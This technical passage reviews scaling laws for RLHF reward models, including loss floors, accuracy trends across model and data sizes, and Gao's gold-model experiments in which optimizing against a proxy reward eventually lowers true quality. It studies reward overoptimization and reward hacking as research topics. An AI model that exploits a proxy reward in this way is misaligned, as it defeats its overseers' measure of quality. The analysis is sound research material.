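| Parameters | No floor | Floor 0.2 | Floor 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.4237 | 0.4237 | 0.4237 |
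| 200 million | 0.3994 | 0.3986 | 0.3969 |
| 1 billion | 0.3730 | 0.3730 | 0.3730 |
| 7 billion | 0.3434 | 0.3464 | 0.3519 |
| 70 billion | 0.3114 | 0.3202 | 0.3346 |
| 1 trillion | 0.2781 | 0.2957 | 0.3217 |

Between 50 million and 1 billion parameters, the curve with a floor of 0.2 stays within 0.001 of the curve with no floor, although its exponent is twice as large. The curve with a floor of 0.3 has four times the exponent of the no-floor curve but stays within about 0.0025 of it, and a small upward shift would halve that gap. Scatter of 0.002 would hide all of these differences.

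The reason is that a log-log plot shows only the local slope. For a curve with floor E and exponent b, the slope has size b(L − E)/L. To match a pure power law with exponent a, the researcher only needs

b = aL/(L − E)

In the middle of the range, L is about 0.398, so a floor of 0.2 requires an exponent of about 0.086 and a floor of 0.3 requires about 0.17. Any floor in between has its own matching exponent.

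The curves diverge when extrapolated. To reach a loss of 0.30, a reward model would need about 170 billion parameters according to the curve with no floor, and 600 billion according to the curve with a floor of 0.2. If the floor is 0.3, no reward model would ever reach that loss. A single extra run at 7 billion parameters would not distinguish the first two curves, because their predicted losses differ there by only 0.003.

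### A small exponent is nearly a logarithm

Power laws with very small exponents are hard to distinguish from log-linear trends for a simple mathematical reason. Write N₀ for a size in the middle of the sweep and L₀ for the loss there. Then

L = L₀·e^(−a ln(N/N₀)) ≈ L₀·[1 − a ln(N/N₀)]

The approximation is good when a ln(N/N₀) is small. In the example, N₀ is 224 million, and the magnitude of a ln(N/N₀) is only 0.064 at either end of the sweep. The straight line differs from the power law by at most 0.0008 over that range, and it falls by 0.012 with each doubling of parameters. It reaches zero loss at about 4 × 10¹⁸ parameters and then becomes negative, which the power law never does.

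Gao and colleagues used this limit to choose their equation for reinforcement learning. They tried a version with a power of the distance from the starting policy, but the best fits had small exponents, so they replaced the power with a logarithm, which removed one constant.

### What statistical theory predicts

Standard statistical theory implies that reward models should learn from comparisons much faster than large networks do. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a reward that is a weighted sum of k features of the prompt and response. The features are known and fixed, and training estimates only their weights. In a language model, this corresponds to freezing the network and training only the scalar head. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, then with probability at least 1 − δ

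error ≤ C·√[(k + log(1/δ))/D]

Here C is a constant, and the error is the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and true score gaps over the training pairs. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this bound.

Near the correct scores, the avoidable loss grows with the square of the error in the score gap, so it falls roughly as k/D, a power law with an exponent of 1. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore roughly halves the avoidable loss.

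Deep networks improve more slowly. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) models their error as a power law in dataset size with an exponent of at most 0.5. Hoffmann's original data exponent for language models was 0.28. Cutting the avoidable loss to a tenth takes 10 times as much data with an exponent of 1, 100 times with 0.5, and about 3,700 times with 0.28.

Large reward models violate several of the theory's assumptions. One is that the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the k features, which leaves only the k weights to estimate. Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT's training changed the features as well as their weights. A network that trains all its parameters has to learn which properties of a response matter, and with more data it can learn rarer ones.

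A rough calculation shows how this slows learning. Suppose a model uses the k most important features. Its avoidable loss has one part proportional to 1/k^s, from the features it ignores, and another proportional to k/D, from estimating the weights. The best k grows as D^(1/(1+s)), and the avoidable loss then falls as D^(−s/(1+s)). For s = 0.5, the exponent is one third. For any s it is below 1, because the model keeps using new data to learn additional features.

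The theory also assumes that one set of true weights generates every label, which is false when labelers have different tastes. Its sample size is the number of independent observations, so when Zhu's group extend the bound to rankings split into pairs, as in InstructGPT, the denominator contains the number of rankings rather than pairs.

Even when every assumption holds, the bound covers only responses like those in the training pairs. Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which a policy that picks the highest-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the reward model was trained on. A pessimistic version of the policy, which lowers the scores of responses that the data cover poorly, has a shortfall proportional to √(k/D).

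### Joint laws and how to split a budget

Bai's formula is the clearest published example of a reward-model scaling law fitted jointly in parameters and comparisons. The group wanted to know whether to collect more data or train larger models. By the formula, doubling the number of comparisons has the same effect as about 2.1 doublings of parameters, whatever the base of the logarithm.

The best way to split a budget between parameters and comparisons depends on what the budget covers. Suppose each comparison has a fixed price and the model's cost is proportional to its number of parameters. Predicted accuracy is then highest when 0.015/(0.015 + 0.007), or 68%, of the budget goes to comparisons. If the budget covers only fine-tuning compute, which is proportional to N × D, trading parameters for comparisons always raises predicted accuracy, so the predicted optimum is the smallest possible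 model with the largest possible dataset. This absurd result comes from extending a log-linear trend beyond the range where it holds.

The joint power law has a balanced optimum. If compute is proportional to N × D, the best model size grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), and the best number of comparisons grows as compute to the power α/(α + β). No published study seems to have fitted this law to the loss of reward models trained on preference comparisons, or derived a compute-optimal split for them. Gao's group could have fitted it to their grid of model and dataset sizes but did not. They found that larger reward models generally improved faster with more comparisons. This fits poorly with the additive form, in which doubling the number of comparisons lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size.

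The closest analogue comes from search engines, where a cross-encoder reranker reads a query and a document together and scores the document, much as a reward model scores a response to a prompt. *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking* (2026) fits an additive joint law to rerankers of 17 to 150 million parameters, measuring data in training steps. For every retrieval metric, the best model size grows more slowly than the square root of compute, so most additional compute should go to data. Human comparisons cost far more than training steps, so developers of reward models cannot simply copy this split.

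Compute is a more natural budget when the training pairs are generated automatically, as in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. Besides its law for parameters, that paper fits a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.0342. By the reasoning Kaplan's group used for language models, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.80, the ratio of the two exponents. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 6.4 times larger and trained on 1.6 times as much data. The paper does not draw this conclusion, and there is good reason for caution because Hoffmann's group overturned Kaplan's very similar split for language models.

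A developer who trains a policy against a reward model can also choose which of the two to enlarge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* varied the size of one while holding the other at 4 billion parameters, so its sweep did not test whether the two effects add up when both sizes change. With reward models that output only a verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter reward model reached a rating of 1645, against 1513 with the sizes swapped. With reward models that reason before the verdict, enlarging the policy gave a rating of 1402, and enlarging the reward model gave 1488. The two splits have the same total parameters but can use different amounts of compute, because writing out the reasoning takes many more tokens.

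## Accuracy against size and data on human comparisons, 2020–2022

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic trained series of reward models on comparisons made by hired workers and measured how accuracy on held-out comparisons changed with model and dataset size. The models are obsolete, but the results are still a useful check on later scaling studies, many of which use forum votes or another reward model's scores instead of comparisons by hired workers.

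### Three sweeps and their gains per doubling

In the earliest of the three studies, Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers a Reddit post with two short summaries and asked which was better. They trained seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model began to approach the accuracy of a single human.

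Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, worked with longer texts. Their fine-tuned version of GPT-3 searched the web through a text-based browser and wrote paragraph-length answers with quoted references. Labelers compared two answers to the same question for factual accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. The reward models had 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the full training set held about 16,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised reward model accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by only about 0.4, although Nakano and colleagues call the parameter trends noisier.

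The third sweep, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used dialogue. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies. In separate conversations they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. This produced about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Each of the seven reward models was about four times larger than the one before. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of both model size and dataset size. The trends were more regular for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for a mixture of the two.

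Bai's group read the data trend off the learning curve of a single pass through the comparisons, instead of training a separate reward model for each dataset size. This is valid with a constant learning rate, because a run stopped after 20,000 comparisons gives the same model as a run on a dataset of 20,000. But the points on one curve share a data order, so their errors are correlated.

The table gives the gains in percentage points of accuracy. The gains for the third sweep come from the helpfulness formula in the previous section, and each possible base of the formula's logarithm has its own row.

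| Sweep | Parameters | Comparisons | Gain per doubling of comparisons | Gain per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (2020) | 160 million–13 billion | 8,000–64,000 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Answers with references (2021) | 760 million–175 billion | up to 16,000 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Helpful dialogue (2022), natural logarithm | 13 million–52 billion | up to about 96,000, including test pairs | 1.0 | 0.5 |
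| Helpful dialogue (2022), base 10 | same | same | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The first two papers report their gains as percentages. If these were relative increases on an accuracy of 70%, the summary gains would be 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points, but their ratio would be the same.

Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy as much as 0.6 doublings of parameters for summaries, 2.1 for dialogue and 4.5 for answers with references (WebGPT). If comparisons have a fixed price and the model's cost is proportional to its size, the rule from the previous section gives comparisons 38% of the budget using the summary figures and 82% using the WebGPT figures.

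### Why the ratio reverses

Several obvious differences between the summary and WebGPT sweeps cannot explain the reversal, because they affect both gains equally. One is noise in the test labels. If a fraction ε of test labels is wrong at random, then

measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true accuracy

and every gain shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε, whether it came from data or from parameters. A different starting accuracy or a different mix of easy and hard pairs also rescales both gains by about the same factor, as long as extra data and extra parameters improve a reward model in similar ways.

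This rescaling can be large. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its family of chat models, tests two reward models, one trained mainly for helpfulness and the other mainly for safety, on the same helpfulness comparisons. On pairs where the labeler had called one response "significantly better", the helpfulness model was 16.1 points more accurate (80.7% against 64.6%). On pairs marked "negligibly better" or unsure, it was only 2.5 points more accurate (54.7% against 52.2%). The gap between the same two models was therefore about six times as large on clear pairs as on doubtful ones. A gain per doubling depends on the test set as much as on the reward models, and only the ratio of the two gains is reasonably safe to compare across studies.

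Noise in the training labels, by contrast, mainly reduces how much information each comparison provides. If each labeler picks the better response with probability p, random errors cut the information in a label to roughly (2p − 1)² of its noiseless value. By the agreement formula given earlier, this equals 2A − 1, where A is the rate at which two labelers agree. Stiennon's group found that labelers agreed 72% of the time, so each label carried about 44% of the information of a perfect one, and 64,000 comparisons carried about as much information as 28,000 clean ones.

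The same arithmetic supports the group's decision to usually collect one label per comparison. A majority vote of three labelers would be right 92.5% of the time, compared with 83.2% for a single labeler, so each comparison would provide 1.6 times as much information at three times the price. The group also found that including low-confidence labels was better than omitting them, and that excluding the labelers with poorer agreement did not help.

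Noisy training labels act like a smaller dataset, and gains per doubling are usually larger on small datasets. Label noise would therefore help explain the reversal only if the WebGPT labels were noisier than the summary labels. Nakano and colleagues argue that references make labels less noisy, since checking a claim against a quoted source is easier than judging it without one. If they are right, label noise makes the reversal harder to explain.

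The range of dataset sizes is a better candidate for explaining the difference in data gains. The last doubling in the WebGPT sweep took the dataset to about 16,000 comparisons, while the last doubling in the summary sweep took it from 32,000 to 64,000. Suppose the avoidable error falls as D^−0.28, the data exponent that Hoffmann's group first reported for language models. Each doubling then gains 0.82 times as much as the one before, or 0.68 times as much after two doublings. That would reduce the WebGPT gain of 1.8 points to 1.2, close to the 1.1 that Stiennon's group measured for summaries. The match is partly luck, because the exponent comes from language models and the two tasks differ, but the calculation shows that the difference in gains needs no special explanation.

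The parameter gains differ more, by a factor of more than four. Measurement error can explain only a little of this difference. With 5,500 evaluation comparisons, each WebGPT accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Over the 7.8 doublings from the smallest model to the largest, this gives the slope of 0.4 an uncertainty of about 0.1. Run-to-run variation of one point per model would add another 0.2. Even with both sources of error, a true slope of 1.8 is very unlikely.

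The range of model sizes probably matters more. Stiennon's sweep spans the region from a few hundred million to a few billion parameters, where Bai's group saw a sharp change on the same comparisons. At 1.8 points per doubling, the sweep gained about 11 points over 6.3 doublings. If half of that gain came from the sharp change, the other half would average only 0.9 points per doubling across the sweep. The WebGPT sweep has one model near the bottom of the region and two above it. If reward models for web answers also improve quickly at small sizes and slowly afterwards, most of the WebGPT range is where improvement is slow.

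The dataset matters as well as the range of sizes. Over the same range, Bai's models followed a fairly regular trend on helpfulness comparisons but a broken one on summaries. If the break depends on the size of the model that wrote the responses, a similar break in the WebGPT sweep would fall at the very top of the size range, because a 175-billion-parameter model wrote most of the answers. Three sizes could not reveal a break there.

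Model size may also matter more for judging summaries, and data more for judging WebGPT answers. Judging a summary requires careful reading of the post, which larger pretrained models do better. Stiennon's group tested this by swapping the roles of the people in a summary. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original 92.9% of the time and the 6.7-billion one 97.2%, which cuts the error rate by more than half. The WebGPT labelers followed detailed instructions on matters such as which sources to trust. Pretraining doesn't teach the particular choices in those instructions, so a reward model has to learn them from the labels. This explanation is a plausible guess, and testing it would require training the same models on equal numbers of comparisons from both datasets.

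### Reward models compared with imitation

Larger pretrained models are better at almost everything, so accuracy might rise with size for reasons that have little to do with learning preferences. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an earlier Anthropic paper by Askell and colleagues, provides a baseline for this by comparing two ways of training models on the same data. Reward models learned from both responses in each pair with the Bradley–Terry loss. Imitation models learned only to reproduce the better response, as in ordinary language modelling, and judged a new pair by picking the response with the higher average log-probability per token.

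The group tried this on nine datasets, which it divided into two kinds. Three were ranked, with responses on a scale of quality and no single right answer. These were Stiennon's summaries, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an event, and pairs of scenarios ordered by how pleasant they are. The other six were binary, meaning that a response is either right or wrong. They included code that passes or fails its tests, the missing last word of a passage, and several sets of moral judgements.

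On ranked data, reward models did much better than imitation models, including on the summaries (64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs), and often improved faster with size. On binary data the two methods performed about equally well. The group's explanation is that an imitation model trained on ranked data must either use only the very best responses, which leaves little data, or learn to imitate many mediocre ones. A reward model can learn from a pair of mediocre responses without learning to imitate either.

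The result is good evidence that, at least for summaries, training on comparisons adds something that size alone does not. The evidence for a difference between ranked and binary data is weaker. Predicting a missing word is almost exactly what pretraining teaches, and the code models had already seen a great deal of similar code. The paper notes that its imitation baselines were very strong on both tasks. Imitation may therefore have kept up because the tasks were close to pretraining, rather than because they were binary. Other researchers, using thousands of times less training data, did find a clear benefit on mathematics problems from learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

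### How far the straight lines can be trusted

The summary sweep covers only three doublings of the dataset, with a total gain of about 3.3 points, so a straight line in log D is almost impossible to tell from a curve that levels off. If the gains shrink as D^−0.28 implies, the three doublings add 1.3, 1.1 and 0.9 points, and the curve stays within about 0.2 points of the line. That gap is smaller than the standard error of an accuracy of 70% measured on 29,000 test pairs, which is 0.27 points. Four more doublings, to about a million comparisons, would add 4.4 points according to the line but 2.3 according to the curve, so a developer who relied on the line could pay for a million labels and get about half the expected improvement.

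None of the three sweeps came with a fitted exponent, which would show how fast the gains shrink. Apart from Bai's formula, the published figures are average slopes. A break in the curve may not show up in an average. The summary data has such a break, so its average slope of 1.8 points per doubling may not fit any part of the curve well.

Random variation between runs is another weakness. For their reward models, Stiennon's group generally tried between three and ten random seeds and kept the one that did best on a development set. This is a sensible way to build a good reward model, but it complicates a sweep over model sizes. If development set scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average 0.7 points higher on that set than the best of three. Giving more seeds to the small models, which need less compute to train, would flatten the measured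 size trend.

All the slopes in the table also come from test comparisons of the same kind as the training data. There is some evidence that the size trend extends to other kinds of comparison, though it comes from only two models, which is too few to establish a trend. Stiennon's group took reward models trained on Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with labelers 62.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion one 66.5%, close to the 66.9% rate at which labelers agreed with each other. The gain was 1.7 points per doubling of model size, almost the same as on Reddit. On a third test, which compared summaries with versions that labelers had minimally edited to improve them, the gain was 1.4 points per doubling.

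The quality of the replies had a larger effect. Bai's group collected comparisons in three stages, first between replies from their initial model, then between replies chosen by best-of-n, and finally between replies from policies trained with reinforcement learning. One reward model trained on all three kinds reached accuracies of 74%, 70% and 67% respectively. By their formula with natural logarithms, a seven-point drop equals the gain from about seven doublings of the dataset. The group suggest that good replies are harder to tell apart, and they confirmed that accuracy falls when the test includes only pairs in which both replies have high scores.

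The labels may also get worse as responses improve. In the 2021 paper, Askell's group had contractors compare chat models of different sizes. The models' ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of size from about 200 million to 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. The group did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and attributed the plateau to the contractors, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. Bai's crowdworkers, most of whom the researchers selected for their writing, agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Current language models write far better responses than those of 2022, so similar workers' comparisons would probably be even noisier, and the gains per doubling measured then would be too high for current models.

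A reward model trained on noisy labels can still be useful because it can average out the errors of individual workers. On about 320 test comparisons, the largest of Bai's reward models agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned only from crowdworkers. This result is only suggestive, since the standard error on so few comparisons is nearly three percentage points.

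### Larger datasets and newer models

Later work supports the direction of both trends more strongly than their slopes. For *Llama 2*, Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons, about 22 times as many as Stiennon's group released, and fine-tuned reward models of several sizes as new labels arrived each week. Larger models were more accurate for a similar volume of data, and accuracy had not levelled off by the end. This suggests that extra human comparisons can remain useful well beyond the scale of the earlier sweeps.

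The weekly collection makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from having more data. Each batch compared responses from the latest versions of the chat model, so the newer comparisons differed from the older ones. The test set combined 1,000 held-out comparisons from every batch. A reward model trained only on the early weeks had no training examples like the later test pairs, so its accuracy would have risen with new data even if the total number of comparisons had stayed the same. Better responses may also have made the later pairs harder, which would hide some of the improvement. Drawing training sets of different sizes evenly from all the weeks would have separated these effects.

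Meta's results on other test sets also show that the number of comparisons is a poor guide to accuracy unless their source is known. The final helpfulness reward model scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, 72.0% on Anthropic's and 80.0% on a set of Reddit votes. Its training data came from a pool of 2.9 million comparisons, of which about 122,000 were Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Bai's formula also gives 72% for a 100-billion-parameter reward model trained on only 80,000 comparisons, all from Anthropic. The test splits and models differ, so the match is rough, but most of the additional comparisons apparently did little to improve accuracy on Anthropic's pairs.

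The report also claims that, all else being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better chat model. Experiments by Frick's and Razin's groups, described earlier, show that this often doesn't hold when the reward models differ in other ways.

The newer *RM-R1* (2025) tests how size affects reward models that reason in writing before they judge. It trains Qwen-2.5-Instruct models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and averages their results over three benchmarks. Larger models performed better and gained more from the training. The paper fits a straight line to the three relative improvements, extends it to 3 and 72 billion parameters, and describes the results as strong support for a scaling law. That description is too strong, because a line through three points leaves only one degree of freedom to test the fit. The line also describes improvement over each untrained model,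 so it is of little use for predicting accuracy itself at other sizes.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* draws more cautious conclusions from a larger sweep. Its fit to the highest ratings its policies reached has a typical error of 52 Elo points, even on the configurations used to fit it. The paper also warns that the results can look better than they are because the learned evaluator used for the ratings also selected the checkpoints.

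Larger published reward models do not always perform better. *RM-R1* reports that the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model outperformed the 20-billion one, and that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model outperformed the 27-billion one. In experiments by Frick's group, however, the larger InternLM2 model was more accurate than the smaller one on questions with verifiable answers. When two published models may differ in more than size, whether the larger one does better can depend on the benchmark.

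## Gold reward model experiments: scaling with parameters

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labels by treating the scores of a large, fixed gold reward model as true quality and training smaller proxy reward models on its labels. They could then track the gold score throughout optimization and fit a curve to it.

### The setup step by step

The experiments use InstructGPT's prompts and networks from the GPT-3 family.

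1. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model serves as the gold model. Its weights never change.
2. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, writes pairs of responses to the same prompts.
3. The gold model scores both responses in each pair, and the one with the higher score always gets the label "preferred". This produces 100,000 comparisons, of which 10% are held out to measure validation loss.
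4. Proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters train on the other 90,000.
5. Best-of-n sampling or PPO optimizes the policy against each proxy, while the gold model scores the results.

Gao's group also tried drawing each label at random with a probability based on the two gold scores, but this gave noisier results.

After the experiments, the group shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. They also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, a step they later judged unnecessary. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average. Finally, they recalibrated the proxies as described earlier.

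The fitted trends exclude the two smallest proxies, so they apply only to proxies large enough to have learned something from the comparisons.

The group estimated best-of-n scores for every n up to N from a single pool of N responses per prompt. If the responses are sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, the chance that response i has the highest proxy score in a random subset of n is C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each gold score by this chance and summing gives the expected gold score of best-of-n, with much less noise than drawing a few subsets at random.

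### Why the square root of KL divergence

Both laws use d = √KL to measure distance from the starting policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* had reported that reward rises roughly in proportion to √KL during reinforcement learning. A short argument explains this for small changes. If training moves the policy's weights a small distance ε in some direction, the expected reward changes in proportion to ε. KL divergence is zero at the start and cannot be negative, so it has a minimum there and grows in proportion to ε². The change in reward is therefore proportional to √KL.

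Bai's group also guessed that a straight line in √KL might be an upper limit on the reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves a limit of this kind for a simplified model in which gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, a policy at KL divergence K can gain at most

K/t + tσ²/2

over the starting policy. The limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), or about 1.41σd.

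With a perfect proxy reward model, best-of-n comes close to this limit. If σ is 1, the expected gain is 1.54 for best-of-10 (d = 1.18) and 3.24 for best-of-1,000 (d = 2.43), or about 1.3d in both cases. A perfect proxy would therefore produce a nearly straight line when gain is plotted against d, and a curve that bends downward is a sign of errors in the proxy.

### The law for best-of-n

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

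R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the slope at the start, and β determines how quickly the slope falls. The derivative, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/2β, and substituting this distance into the law gives a peak height of α²/4β. The score returns to its starting level at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. (One caption in the paper gives the maximum score as α/2β, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

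The paper shows the coefficients only in plots, so this example uses invented values, α = 0.6 and β = 0.12. The curve peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The peak height is 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. The last column of the table shows an alternative curve, discussed below.

| n | KL (nats) | d | d(0.6 − 0.12d) | d(0.493 − 0.208 log d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
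| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Most of the gain in gold score comes from the first 100 samples, and going from 100 to 1,400 adds only 0.04. The score would return to its starting level at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion samples, so in practice best-of-n with this proxy would never do worse than the starting policy on average.

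A better proxy can move the peak to a sample count that no realistic experiment could reach, so the peak's height can only be extrapolated. If β falls by a third to 0.08 and α stays the same, the peak rises from 0.75 to 1.13, but reaching it takes about 3.5 million samples instead of 1,400.

### How demanding was the advance prediction?

The best evidence for the best-of-n law is the successful advance prediction mentioned earlier, from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000. The size of this extrapolation depends on how it is measured. The number of samples grew sixtyfold and the KL divergence grew from about 6 nats to 10, but d grew only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

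The test was still useful, because other plausible formulas give different predictions over that interval. The last column of the table shows a curve with the form that the group chose for reinforcement learning, with constants set to match the example at n = 10 and n = 1,000. Between those points the two curves differ by at most 0.024, which a little noise could hide. At n = 60,000 the example curve predicts 0.70 and has passed its peak, while the reinforcement learning form predicts 0.80 and is still rising.

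The gap between the two curves is proportional to β. A large proxy with a small β gives a nearly straight line whichever form is correct, so the prediction is a stricter test for small proxies than for large ones.

### The law for reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning the fitted law is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with its own values of α and β. The derivative is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β·e^(α/β − 1). The score returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

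With invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 0.90 when d = 4.48, a KL divergence of 20 nats, and returns to its starting level at 148 nats. The decline is much more gradual than in the best-of-n law, because log d grows more slowly than d.

The law has a flaw at the origin. As d approaches zero, log d goes to minus infinity and the slope becomes infinite, although the small-step argument implies a finite one. Gao's group say that the law probably does not hold there. They rejected an alternative with log(1 + d) in place of log d, which has a slope of α at the origin, because it extrapolated poorly. The flaw hardly matters for a single training run. In the example, with σ = 1, the law exceeds the theoretical limit of 1.41d only below about 0.0001 nats.

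The flaw matters more in the group's analysis of iterated training, in which developers periodically collect new labels and train a new reward model. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same from round to round. The gains then add up to

k·R(d/k) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so iteration adds βd log k. In the example, dividing the distance to the peak into four rounds would add 1.24 to a score of 0.90. More rounds would increase the gain without limit, because each round becomes shorter and stays closer to the origin, where the slope is infinite. With a finite slope at the origin, the total could not exceed that slope times d. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, but they do not know where.

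The two laws describe different curves partly because reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence for the same improvement. When the group plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger increase in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher than best-of-n's.

### How the coefficients change with size

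To study the effect of proxy size, Gao's group kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and approximately linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count N. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit all sizes, and only β changed. In both laws, β fell as the proxies grew.

Size therefore enters the reinforcement learning law in a simple way:

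R(d, N) = d[α − (b₀ − b₁ log N) log d]

The reinforcement learning law has three constants, which describe the gold score for every proxy size and distance. The best-of-n law has four, because α also changes with proxy size. A developer can estimate these constants from small proxies, then calculate the coefficients for a larger proxy and the position and height of its gold score peak. For reinforcement learning, if α is constant and larger than β, a falling β makes the peak higher and moves it to a greater distance.

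Unlike a power law in loss, these laws describe the coefficients of a curve. They have no exponent for parameter count and no loss floor, and they cannot predict a proxy's validation loss or accuracy. Finding the position of the peak from a power law for loss would require another law connecting loss to α and β.

In reinforcement learning, the constant α is the gold score at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero and R = α. If all proxies have the same α, their curves meet at a KL divergence of 1 nat, where size makes no difference to the gold score. Larger proxies do better beyond that point, but the law implies that smaller ones do better below it. This is hard to believe and may be another sign that the law is wrong near the origin. Whether α is constant across sizes also depends on the unit of KL divergence. If Gao's group had used bits, the curves would still meet at the same point, but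 the fitted α would vary with size.

A logarithmic trend in β cannot continue indefinitely. If β falls from 0.20 to 0.10 between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, the same trend reaches zero at 3 trillion, where the best-of-n law predicts an infinitely high peak. The trend must change before then, but a fit to the smaller proxies cannot determine where.

Small errors in the coefficients also change the predicted position of the peak more than its predicted height. If the true β is 10% lower than the estimate in the best-of-n example, the peak moves from 6.3 to 7.7 nats and its height rises from 0.75 to 0.83. In the reinforcement learning example, the same error moves the peak from 20 to 35 nats, while its height rises only from 0.90 to 1.07. The law therefore predicts how much a developer can gain from reinforcement learning more accurately than when to stop. However, the curve is fairly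 flat near its peak, so stopping somewhat early or late loses little reward.

The setup may also account for part of the measured effect of size. In the conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues add that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, so β may fall faster with size in these experiments than it would with human labelers.

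### What the laws do not predict

Gao's group could not find a satisfactory law for the proxy's score, which is a practical problem because it is the score a developer can watch during training. For best-of-n, the proxy scores looked linear in d but were slightly concave, and a linear fit did not work well. The equations for the gold score fitted the proxy scores with a much smaller β, but systematically underestimated them at higher KL divergence.

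One possible cause of the concavity is the shape of the score distribution. Normally distributed scores would give a line that bends very slightly upward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found that the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts all had a longer tail on the low side. The best of n draws from such a distribution improves more slowly at large n. If the scores from Gao's proxies had a similar shape, we would expect a concave curve.

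The laws also describe averages over many prompts. The gold score for a single prompt can have several peaks, and the smooth curve appears only after averaging. In one example from the paper, a 12-million-parameter proxy scores answers to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 selects "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selects an answer about a tornado, which has a gold score of −0.34, and best-of-30,000 selects one about a pothole, which has a gold score of 0.55. The proxy scores for these three answers rise from 0.23 to 0.90 to 0.95.

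More recent theory gives some support for a single peak in average true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, expected true reward has at most one interior turning point as optimization increases. The theorem covers best-of-n and also holds when reward is plotted against KL divergence. It allows expected true reward to rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, but it does not show that the curve is quadratic.

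The logarithmic form for training is also less certain than the quadratic form for best-of-n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested it on methods such as DPO that train the policy without a separate reward model. Using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores, d(α − β log d) had half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which Gao's group used for best-of-n, did about as well as the logarithmic form. The evidence is therefore stronger for √KL as the horizontal axis than for the logarithm.

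### Policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues compared policies of only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, larger policies peaked earlier in training when the reward model generated reasoning before its verdict. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps, the 4-billion one after about 320, and the two smaller ones after roughly 460, near the end of the run. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the first study measured peaks by KL divergence and the second by training steps. In Gao's experiments, the larger policy had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps.

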